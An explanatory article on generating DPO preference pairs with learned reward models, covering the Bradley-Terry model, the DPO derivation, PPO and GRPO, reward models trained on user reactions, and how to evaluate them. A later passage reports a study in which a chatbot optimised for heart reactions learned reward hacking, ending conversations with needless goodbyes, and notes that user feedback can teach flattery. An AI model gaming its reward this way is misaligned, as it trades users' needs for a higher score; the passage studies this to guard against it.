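# Generating preference pairs from a learned reward model for direct preference optimisation

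## What reward models, preference pairs and DPO are

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The marks can come from people or from a reward model, a second model that learns from records of people's choices to score any response. A higher score predicts a more favourable human judgement. Developers use a reward model when they need far more comparisons than they can pay people to make, or when nobody has compared the responses yet.

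Suppose a developer gives a language model the same prompt four times. The prompt, an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), comes from a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Because the model picks its words partly at random, it produces four different responses. The first apologises, offers a reason and proposes a new date. The second apologises but leaves out the date, and the third is polite but much too long. The fourth advises the student to say only that it was a busy week. The reward model scores each response in light of the prompt, giving them, say, 2.1, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.9 respectively. The developer marks the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and drops the other two. The reward gap of this pair is 3.0. The developer repeats these steps over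 many thousands of prompts to build a dataset, then uses DPO to train the language model on it.

Liquid AI turned scores into preference pairs in the same way for its LFM2 models. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the company started from about a million conversations and sampled five responses to each from its own model. It scored these along with the responses already in the data, took the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected, and kept about 700,000 conversations. The scores came from a panel of general language models acting as judges, whereas the procedure described here uses a reward model trained on human choices.

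### The policy, the reward model and the Bradley-Terry model

The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (RL). It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, written π(y|x), where π is the policy, y is the response and x is the prompt.

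Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before training on preferences. They collect prompts with good example responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable, so that it imitates them. They then keep a frozen copy of the resulting model as the reference model, π₀ in the formulas below, and measure all later drift against it.

The reward model often starts from the same SFT model, with one added layer that outputs a single number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO. Records of human choices contain no scores, however, only the information that someone preferred one response to another. Fitting a score to them takes an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

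P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r(x, y) is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one. If one response scores 1 point higher, people prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. To train the reward model, developers adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

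The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any predicted choice, so a score of 2.1 has no meaning on its own. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

The assumption implies that preferences are transitive, but a group's preferences may not be. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people each rank three responses consistently, but two of them prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so a reward model fitted to the group's pooled choices will not capture it.

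### What training tries to maximise

A policy that simply chased the highest score would be a poor result. The reward model is accurate only for responses of roughly the kind it learned from, and the policy might also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues give both reasons for the standard objective, which sets a price on moving away from the reference model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

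The average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself produces. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), again over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy more often produces responses that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β (beta) sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase reward.

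For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. A policy identical to the reference model gets an average reward of 0.7 with no divergence penalty. A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 2 but a divergence penalty of 1.61, which leaves 0.39. The best policy lies between these two and can be calculated with an exact formula.

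### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation begins with the objective. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), sets out every line of the algebra; the outline is as follows. Writing the KL divergence as an average turns the objective into the average, over responses from π, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm. The quantity to minimise is the average of

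log( π(y|x) / ( π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) ) )

The denominator is the reference model with a new weighting: the reference probability of each response, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. These products do not add up to 1, so they do not yet form a probability distribution. Dividing each by their total, Z(x), makes them one:

Z(x) = sum over all responses y of π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

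After this division the expression is a KL divergence between the policy and the reweighted reference model, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy at all. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore the reweighted reference model itself:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Researchers knew this result before DPO, but it was hard to use. Z(x) is a sum over every response that a language model could possibly give, and estimating it is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues read the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

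r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The troublesome term is still there, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. When this expression replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula, Z(x) cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) )

Everything on the right is now something a computer can calculate from the two models. The DPO loss for a pair with y₁ chosen and y₂ rejected is minus the logarithm of this probability:

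loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) )

The DPO loss is the same loss that fits a reward model to human choices, but with the implicit reward, β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), in place of the score. Training on this loss fits a reward function and a policy at once, because each determines the other.

For each pair, the DPO loss uses four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. Since the reference model never changes, developers can compute and store its log-probabilities before training, which by Lambert's estimate halves peak memory use. The training loop doesn't involve sampling or a separate reward model.

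Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to a weight. The weight is the sigmoid of the difference in implicit reward, rejected minus chosen. It is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. On the first step the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is one half. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

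### A check with numbers

The formulas are consistent with each other for the three responses above. When β is 1, the optimal policy's probability for each response is its reference probability times exp(reward), divided by the sum of these products over all three responses, which is 2.793.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
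|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.350 and a divergence of 0.323 from the reference model. Subtracting the divergence from the reward gives 1.027, which is higher than the result for the unchanged reference model (0.7) or the policy that always answers C (0.39). This value is also log Z, and each implicit reward in the last column is the true reward minus log Z. The shift is the same for all three answers, so the difference between C and A is still 2, as in the original scores. Halving β to 0.5 would raise the probability of C to about 0.80, while increasing β to 5 would lower it to about 0.26.

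The only preference information DPO uses is which response is marked "chosen". If people compared C with A many times and behaved as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, C would win about 88% of the comparisons, and the loss would be lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 2. If a developer instead always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen, C wins every time, and the loss keeps falling as the difference grows past 2. How much the policy then changes depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β.

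### Where the score enters in reinforcement learning

RL optimises the same objective using the reward model's scores directly, rather than first turning them into pairs. The classic version of RLHF, used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) to produce the InstructGPT models, relies on proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates a response, the reward model scores the finished text, and PPO uses the score to update the policy before sampling again. In the set-up of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the score counts as a reward on the last token only, and every token also carries a small penalty for departing from the reference model. Another network, the value model, estimates from an unfinished response how much reward is still to come. PPO makes tokens more probable where the outcome was better than this estimate and less probable where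 it was worse, and it limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability. This process is resource-intensive. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SLiC-HF* that the value and reward networks may each be as large as the policy, and that sampling inside the training loop slows every step.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the need for a value model, which is typically the same size as the policy. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses and the reward model scores them all. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the group were A, B and C from the example, with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the results would be about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Training would make C more probable and A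 less probable, while B's result of 0 would favour neither change. GRPO limits updates in the same way as PPO, but usually applies the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. Because GRPO judges each response only relative to the others in its group, developers often use many more samples per prompt than with PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

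Both algorithms use the size of the score, so they reinforce a response far above the baseline more strongly than one slightly above it. Standard DPO uses the score only to decide which response in a pair is preferred, so it treats a pair with a reward gap of 3.0 the same as a pair with a gap of 0.1. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, gives this limitation as one motive for the many later variants of DPO.

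### Why the reward model came back

DPO was attractive in 2023 because it did away with the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" and stressed that DPO needed neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. Practitioners soon began training reward models again for use with DPO. The loss is unchanged, but before computing it, they use the reward model to decide which of two newly generated responses to mark as chosen.

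Rafailov and colleagues already used this method in one of the original DPO experiments. To teach a model to write positive film reviews, they had it generate texts and used a ready-made sentiment classifier to pick the more positive text in each pair. They could rely on the classifier because it defined the experiment's goal. No such classifier exists for ordinary helpfulness, and the nearest substitute is a reward model trained on human choices.

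The simplest reason to use a reward model is that human labels are scarce. In principle, DPO starts by sampling two responses to each prompt from the reference model and asking people to compare them, but Rafailov and colleagues noted that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets than gather new judgements. A reward model trained on a small number of judgements can label many more pairs. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) calls the human (or other trusted) labels "gold" and the reward model's labels "silver". Across its four synthetic tasks, it used between 2,600 and 5,600 gold labels and between 16,000 and 64,000 silver ones. Researchers studying DPO itself also replace human labels with a model's. The experiments in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) rely on PairRM, an existing preference model, because human annotation would be too expensive.

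The other practical reason is that most existing human labels are for other models' responses. Zhao and colleagues used summarisation data with 64,000 human preferences over summaries by several models. The dialogue data in the DPO paper came from a large model that Rafailov and colleagues could not identify. They had to build a stand-in for the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch with the model that wrote them.

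The mismatch matters because DPO directly adjusts the probabilities of the responses in the data and affects other responses only indirectly. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy example in which the reference model gives two responses equal probability and a third zero probability. The dataset holds one pair, with the first response preferred to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second response has probability zero, even if much of the remaining probability goes to the third, which does not appear in the data. The RL objective prevents this, because giving the third response any probability would incur an infinite KL penalty. The example is exaggerated, because real models never assign a response exactly zero probability, but it shows why it is risky to train on pairs that cover the policy's likely responses poorly.

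Sampling from the policy itself and labelling the samples with a reward model addresses this. Zhao and colleagues did so with a related loss in May 2023, shortly before DPO appeared. They drew eight summaries per document from their SFT model and formed pairs using a ranking model trained on the human preferences. Training on these pairs went smoothly, but when they trained directly on the human pairs, the summaries kept getting longer. Stopping that training at a well-chosen point still produced summaries that beat human-written references in 83% of comparisons, against 86% for the best version with sampled pairs. The ranking model that had labelled the sampled pairs also judged these comparisons, which probably inflated the 86% figure.

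*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares training on human preference pairs with training on the model's own responses labelled by a reward model, using DPO's loss for both. With a language model as judge, using the model's own responses raised the win rate against the reference responses from 24% to 40% in dialogue, but only from 68% to 69% in summarisation. Human raters disagreed with the automatic judge on summarisation. When asked to pick the best of three systems, they chose the one trained on human pairs 21% of the time and the one trained on the model's own responses 10% of the time. The third system, whose pairs came from an estimate of the optimal policy, won both tasks. Average quality ratings also favoured human pairs over the model's own responses, 3.84 to 3.74, so the result is not just an effect of similar systems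 splitting the vote. Fresh responses with machine labels are therefore not always better than human pairs, and the benefit seems to depend on how badly the human pairs fit the model.

*CroCo* (2026) supports the concern about other models' responses. DPO improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings when the pairs consisted of its own responses. With responses from another model, aya-3B, scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. The paper attributes the gap to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. However, aya-3B is the smaller model, and weaker responses may explain part of the gap.

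The fit also worsens during training, because the policy changes while the pairs stay fixed, so new responses have to be sampled and labelled. In online DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the current policy generates several responses at every step, a reward model scores them, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the pair, and the DPO loss is applied immediately. Human annotators could not keep up with this loop, so it needs an automatic labeller. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), online DPO performed about as well as GRPO and clearly better than DPO on a fixed dataset.

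These reasons explain why a reward model is convenient, but not whether it can contribute anything that DPO could not have extracted from the same human choices. Singhal and colleagues compared the two approaches on four synthetic tasks, giving both the same 50,000 gold labels so that the reward model had no extra human information. DPO on fresh samples, labelled by a reward model trained on those labels, beat ordinary DPO on every task. On one, where the goal was to use as many different nouns as possible, it scored 33.2 against 12. The models were small and the goals artificial. Singhal and colleagues suspect that judging responses is easier to learn than producing them, as Liu and colleagues had argued. The derivation of DPO does not predict this advantage, because it treats the policy and the reward model as two forms of one function, and Singhal and colleagues described the practical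 value of a separate reward model as an open question.

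## Training a reward model to predict what users choose

A reward model is usually a language model that can already follow instructions, with a new layer that outputs a score after the model has processed the prompt and the whole response. The new layer starts with arbitrary weights, so the score is meaningless until the model is trained on pairs of responses that somebody has compared.

The model scores the two responses in a pair separately, and the Bradley-Terry loss measures how well the scores predict the recorded choice. If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 0.69. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each update raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, with the same weighting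 as in DPO, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections.

Developers must also choose a starting model, a dataset and the number of passes through it. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models while varying these choices. In mathematics, the starting model mattered most, and reward models that began as Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters beat ones that began as Llama models ten times as large. One public preference dataset helped most with safety and staying on topic, another helped most with factual accuracy, and a mixture of the two gave the best average for every starting model. Developers have usually made only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, but eight of the 18 best models in these experiments were trained with two passes.

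### When users leave only reactions

The Bradley-Terry loss requires two responses to the same prompt, but chatbot users normally see one response, and a few of them tap a heart or a thumb. Developers can train the reward model on these reactions as a classifier that predicts the probability of a positive reaction from the conversation and the response. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to what the user did. The predicted probability then serves as the response's score.

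A user's reaction depends on more than the response. A user who has just said thank you may be more likely to leave a heart whatever comes next, and a classifier can reduce its loss just by recognising such conversations. Both responses in a preference pair follow the same conversation, so this influence cancels out.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, randomly deleted one response from each pair in a public dataset of comparisons, leaving single responses labelled "accepted" or "rejected". A classifier trained on these was 3% less accurate at ranking new pairs than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the intact pairs. The gap shrank as the data grew and became marginal above 100,000 examples. The test probably understates the accuracy lost by training on real user reactions. Random deletion makes every prompt equally likely to carry either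 label, so the prompt doesn't give the classifier the misleading clue it gives in a live product.

### What each kind of choice measures

Paid annotators compare responses side by side while following written instructions, which lets a developer choose the prompts and define what "better" means. Annotation is expensive. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the RLHF course, puts a typical contract at about $500,000 and notes that buyers throw out much of the first batches. Because annotators didn't need the answers themselves, their labels measure how well a response fits the instructions, which may differ from what users want. Many annotators also grade how strongly they prefer a response (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but most developers reduce the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

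Side-by-side votes come from people judging answers to their own prompts. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses, and the public site Chatbot Arena asks visitors to vote between two models. The responses are often so similar that the votes are noisy, and an interface without a "tie" button records a preference even when the voter has none.

Reactions are easy to collect, but few users leave them, and the lack of a reaction does not mean that a response was bad. Han and colleagues tested whether reactions are related to lasting satisfaction by comparing users' first-day feedback with whether they were still active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of responses with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. These are correlations, and people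 who already like a product may both react more and stay longer.

Clicks are plentiful, but they measure interest in something the user has not yet read or bought. They work best when everything except the text stays the same. Advertisers often try several texts with the same image and audience, and Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, paired these texts and treated the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these pairs ranked similar texts better than a model trained to predict each text's click-through rate directly. Using the pairwise model as the reward for PPO, with an added penalty on length, raised click-through rates by 6.7% in a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers. Advertisers usually want sales, but Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases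 are too rare to give a clear signal. The trial therefore does not show whether the reward model raises sales.

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mirroring Users* that public datasets from recommender systems typically list the items people chose but not the other items on the screen. The datasets also contain accidental clicks and don't record why people chose what they did. A model can't learn from comparisons without the alternatives, so Wei and colleagues had to construct plausible lists around each chosen item. Fine-tuning a small language model on these lists still improved its predictions of what users picked.

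Follow-up messages can explain what was wrong with a response. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% tried the same request again with some feedback, such as a correction or a clarification, and only 1.25% were praise. A complaint concerns a single response, but a preference pair needs two, so Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite the response in light of the complaint. They used the rewrite as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. Many complaints are unclear or unreasonable, or contradict the earlier request. Training on all the rewrites raised the win rate by only 2.5 points in a test based on users' histories, while filtering them with reward models first raised it by 23.4 points.

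### Choosing which responses to compare

Developers who commission comparisons also decide which responses the annotators see. They commonly sample N responses, ask annotators for the best, and pair it with the worst or a random one of the rest. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (May 2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar worked out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs if the annotator always identifies the best response correctly.

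The mathematics is simplest when the rejected response is a separate random sample. The score that minimises the loss is then the logarithm of how much more often a response appears as a winner than as an ordinary sample. If no single response is very likely, this works out as

score ≈ (N − 1) · log F + a constant for each prompt

where F is the share of the model's samples that the response beats. Better responses have a higher F, so the learned scores put responses in the right order. The gaps between scores, however, depend on N and on the other samples, and not on how much better people find one response than another. A response at the 90th percentile scores 0.59 above one at the median when N is 2, and 8.8 above it when N is 16. A reward gap of 3 can therefore mean quite different things in two reward models.

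In practice, both responses come from the same N samples, so the better one wins every time. As with DPO on pairs labelled by score, the loss then has no minimum unless something limits the scores. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, with such a limit, the learned score gaps approach those of the simple case as N grows.

A larger N produces wider gaps, which are easier to learn from few examples because a small error in the scores is less likely to reverse a ranking. However, the winners all come from the top of the range, so the data contain few comparisons between middling responses. If the best response is paired with the worst, a very large N would produce almost the same comparison repeatedly. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N with more prompts or pairs when labels are easy to obtain.

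Their experiments partly support this. On synthetic data with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 outperformed N = 8 by up to 10%. On real prompts, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2, using a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses. A small N never outperformed a large one on the real prompts, where the labels came from an existing reward model rather than from people.

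The mix of sampled responses also affects accuracy, because two responses are easier to tell apart when many samples fall between them in quality. For a safety dataset, where the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable responses, adding low-scoring samples improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

### A reward model for heart reactions

Han and colleagues carried out the whole process in a live product, Meta's AI chatbot. Users can press on a response to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The reward model, P[Love], predicts the probability of a heart from the response and up to ten earlier turns of conversation. It is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a classification layer.

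The training set had a million examples. A random sample of that size would have contained only about a thousand hearts, so Han and colleagues raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%. This inflates the predicted probabilities, but it should not change the ranking of responses, because it multiplies the odds for all of them by roughly the same factor.

Han and colleagues tested P[Love] on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example. A randomly picked response with a heart scored higher than a randomly picked one without a heart 85% of the time. The correlation between score and response length was only 0.10. If the reward model favoured long answers, a policy could easily raise its score by writing longer ones. They then used P[Love] to score responses to the same 10,000 prompts from ten earlier versions of the chatbot's language model. The versions' average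 scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version had gone live.

Both results are weaker evidence for making preference pairs than they look, because DPO pairs depend on ranking several responses to the same prompt, and neither figure measures that. The 85% figure compares responses from different conversations, so some of it may come from recognising the kinds of conversation that attract hearts. The 0.95 figure is based on averages over thousands of prompts, for models that nobody had trained to earn hearts.

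Han and colleagues then used P[Love] to train a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses, and training made the highest-scoring one more probable, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Unlike DPO, this method used no rejected response. Two further reward models, for helpfulness and safety, scored responses to their own sets of prompts, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Three versions of the policy differed only in the weight on P[Love], and each answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

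| Weight on P[Love] | Change in live heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's 28% gain raised hearts from about 0.100% to 0.128% of responses. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These intervals are valid only if prompts are independent, but one user can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The aggressive version's gain is still clear, but the moderate version's could be close to zero.

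The replies became more cheerful but hardly changed in length, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. Both versions trained with P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end the conversation. This came from the training data, where people often left a heart as they signed off, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye on that turn and every turn after it.

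The P[Love] reward model predicted the success of ordinary models very well, but it gave high scores to needless goodbyes once a policy was heavily optimised against it. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score through features that do not make its responses better. User feedback can also teach a policy to flatter and manipulate. Han and colleagues limited the problem by lowering the weight on P[Love]. They suggest it would be better to count the P[Love] score only for responses that the helpfulness model also rates highly.

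### Adding a description of the user

A single reward model reflects average tastes, so whichever style of answer it favours, many users would have chosen a different one. Jin and colleagues found that, among 5,000 WildChat users, about 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers a beginner could follow. Half wanted expansive answers and 36% wanted short ones.

To account for these differences, Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise each user's past conversations in a short persona. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters used the persona to generate 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model that was also given the persona scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen response in a preference pair, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. They trained the policy on these pairs with online DPO. For comparison, they trained another policy on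 the same prompts, using scores that ignored the personas.

The test used later conversations from 100 users. A judge compared each new response with the one ChatGPT had given and decided which suited the user better. The policy trained with personas won 61.0% of these comparisons, against 52.7% for the policy trained without them and 38.2% for the starting model. Training with personas did not lower performance on AlpacaEval 2, a general benchmark without user histories, where the length-controlled win rates were 77.9% with personas and 77.0% without.

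The study used a general reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and added the persona to its input as text. The model had not been trained on the choices of particular users, so the study does not show how well it predicts them. The judge was also a language model, OpenAI's o3, which wrote its own summary of the user's history and then simulated the user's verdict. Both the training signal and the test therefore rely on a model's prediction of what a person would like. Jin and colleagues also ran a human study, in which ten participants judged 50 responses each and preferred the persona-trained policy to the starting model 74.0% of the time. That comparison leaves out the policy trained without personas, so it provides no human evidence for the 8.3-point gain from the personas themselves.

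### Checking a reward model before using it

The most common check on a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons, the share of pairs outside the training data in which it scores the chosen response higher. People disagree with one another and with themselves, so a useful model may fall far short of 100%. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to predict which of two email subject lines would attract more clicks on the social network Nextdoor. It was right 66.85% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a general language model that was only prompted. Even at that accuracy, letting the reward model choose between a subject line written by ChatGPT and the opening words of the post raised visits to the site by 1%, while always sending ChatGPT's line reduced them by 2.8%. Because tastes change, the company measured the model's accuracy every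 day and retrained it if accuracy fell by more than 10%.

A Bradley-Terry reward model is calibrated if its reward gaps match how often users choose the higher-scoring response. At a gap of 1, for example, that response should win about 73% of comparisons. To check this, a developer groups held-out pairs by predicted probability and counts how often the higher-scoring response wins in each group. Two models can rank every pair identically and still differ in calibration, which matters when a developer uses the reward gap to decide which pairs to keep.

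Accuracy also depends on whose responses are in the test. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained several reward models for the same policy. One was trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. It ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs sampled from the policy, where guessing would give 50%. Another, trained only on the policy's own samples, ranked 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of policy pairs correctly. A test on public data would have favoured the first model, although the second is better at ranking the responses it would have to score in training. The direct check is to sample pairs from the policy, have people compare them, and measure how often the reward model ranks them the same way.

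Public benchmarks can serve as a first filter for reward models and take fewer resources to run. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues built mostly from unpublished prompts by real users, has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five areas, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth area contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers. Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best model in the published results, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model acting as a judge,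 averaged 79.5%.

Newer benchmarks test narrower skills. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, describes Long-form RewardBench, which uses document-length responses and varies where the errors occur. It also covers *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a reward model can follow one user's criteria when both responses are of similar general quality. Jin and colleagues assumed that Athene-RM-8B had this ability.

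### Why accuracy does not predict training results

A benchmark score is useful only if reward models with higher scores lead to better policies. Malik and colleagues tested this first by using 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests. The quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. When they then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, the correlation largely disappeared. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

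Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy. They had started from a different model than the policy had, or had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-ranked reward model to their own starting model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

*R-Align* (2026) gives a starker example, with reward models that write out an assessment before reaching a verdict. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar benchmark scores, and each was used to train the same smaller model with RL. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

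Razin and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but RL also uses their size. If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same score, RL has almost nothing to reinforce. Reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's samples and their mean, measures how much the scores differ.

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0, 1 and 2, so the variance of the scores is 0.61. A second reward model that scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02 ranks them equally well, but its variance is 10,000 times smaller. Multiplying its scores by 100 would solve the problem. This would not help a model whose scores differ widely only for responses that the policy almost never gives, because the scale would already be as wide as the training could tolerate.

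Razin and colleagues proved that the time RL needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power of −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is. Since the variance depends on the outputs the policy tends to produce, a reward model that works well for one policy may work badly for another.

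To test the theory, they used an existing reward model's scores as the true reward, in place of human judgement. They then built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave likely responses similar scores. After the same amount of RL, the policy trained on it had gained less true reward than policies trained on reward models with accuracies of around 60% to 75%. In the first couple of passes through the data, even training on the true reward raised it more slowly than training on one of the imperfect models.

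Across the reward models in this experiment, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own samples. The negative correlation is due in large part to the artificial model, and the experiment included only a few models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. High variance alone was not enough in a second experiment with public reward models. Training with the highest-variance model raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the best policies. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because with an inaccurate reward model the true reward levels off sooner and may start to fall.

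The argument about variance applies less directly to standard DPO, which ignores the size of the reward gap. Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring samples also resembles the best-of-16 test, in which benchmark accuracy predicted performance well. This suggests that accuracy on the policy's own samples should matter more for making DPO pairs than it does in RL, and variance should matter less. Neither Razin and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues tested this by running DPO on pairs labelled by their reward models.

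## Choosing prompts and sampling candidate responses

Before scoring responses, a developer must choose the prompts, the model that answers them, how many responses to sample for each prompt, and how random the sampling should be. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recent recipe. The team drew most of its prompts at random from the SFT data and added one set of safety instructions. Each SFT model then generated four responses to every prompt, and a general language model scored them.

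### Which prompts to use

The easiest prompts to use are those in the SFT data, which the developer already has. Since the reward model supplies the labels, developers can also use prompts for which nobody has written or compared any responses. Liu and colleagues tried this by training a policy and a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts, then making pairs from news articles. With DPO's loss, the policy's win rate on news summaries was 37.4% after training on the human Reddit pairs alone, and 38.6% after training on the model's own news summaries, labelled by the reward model. The gain is small, and it depends on the reward model staying accurate on unfamiliar prompts.

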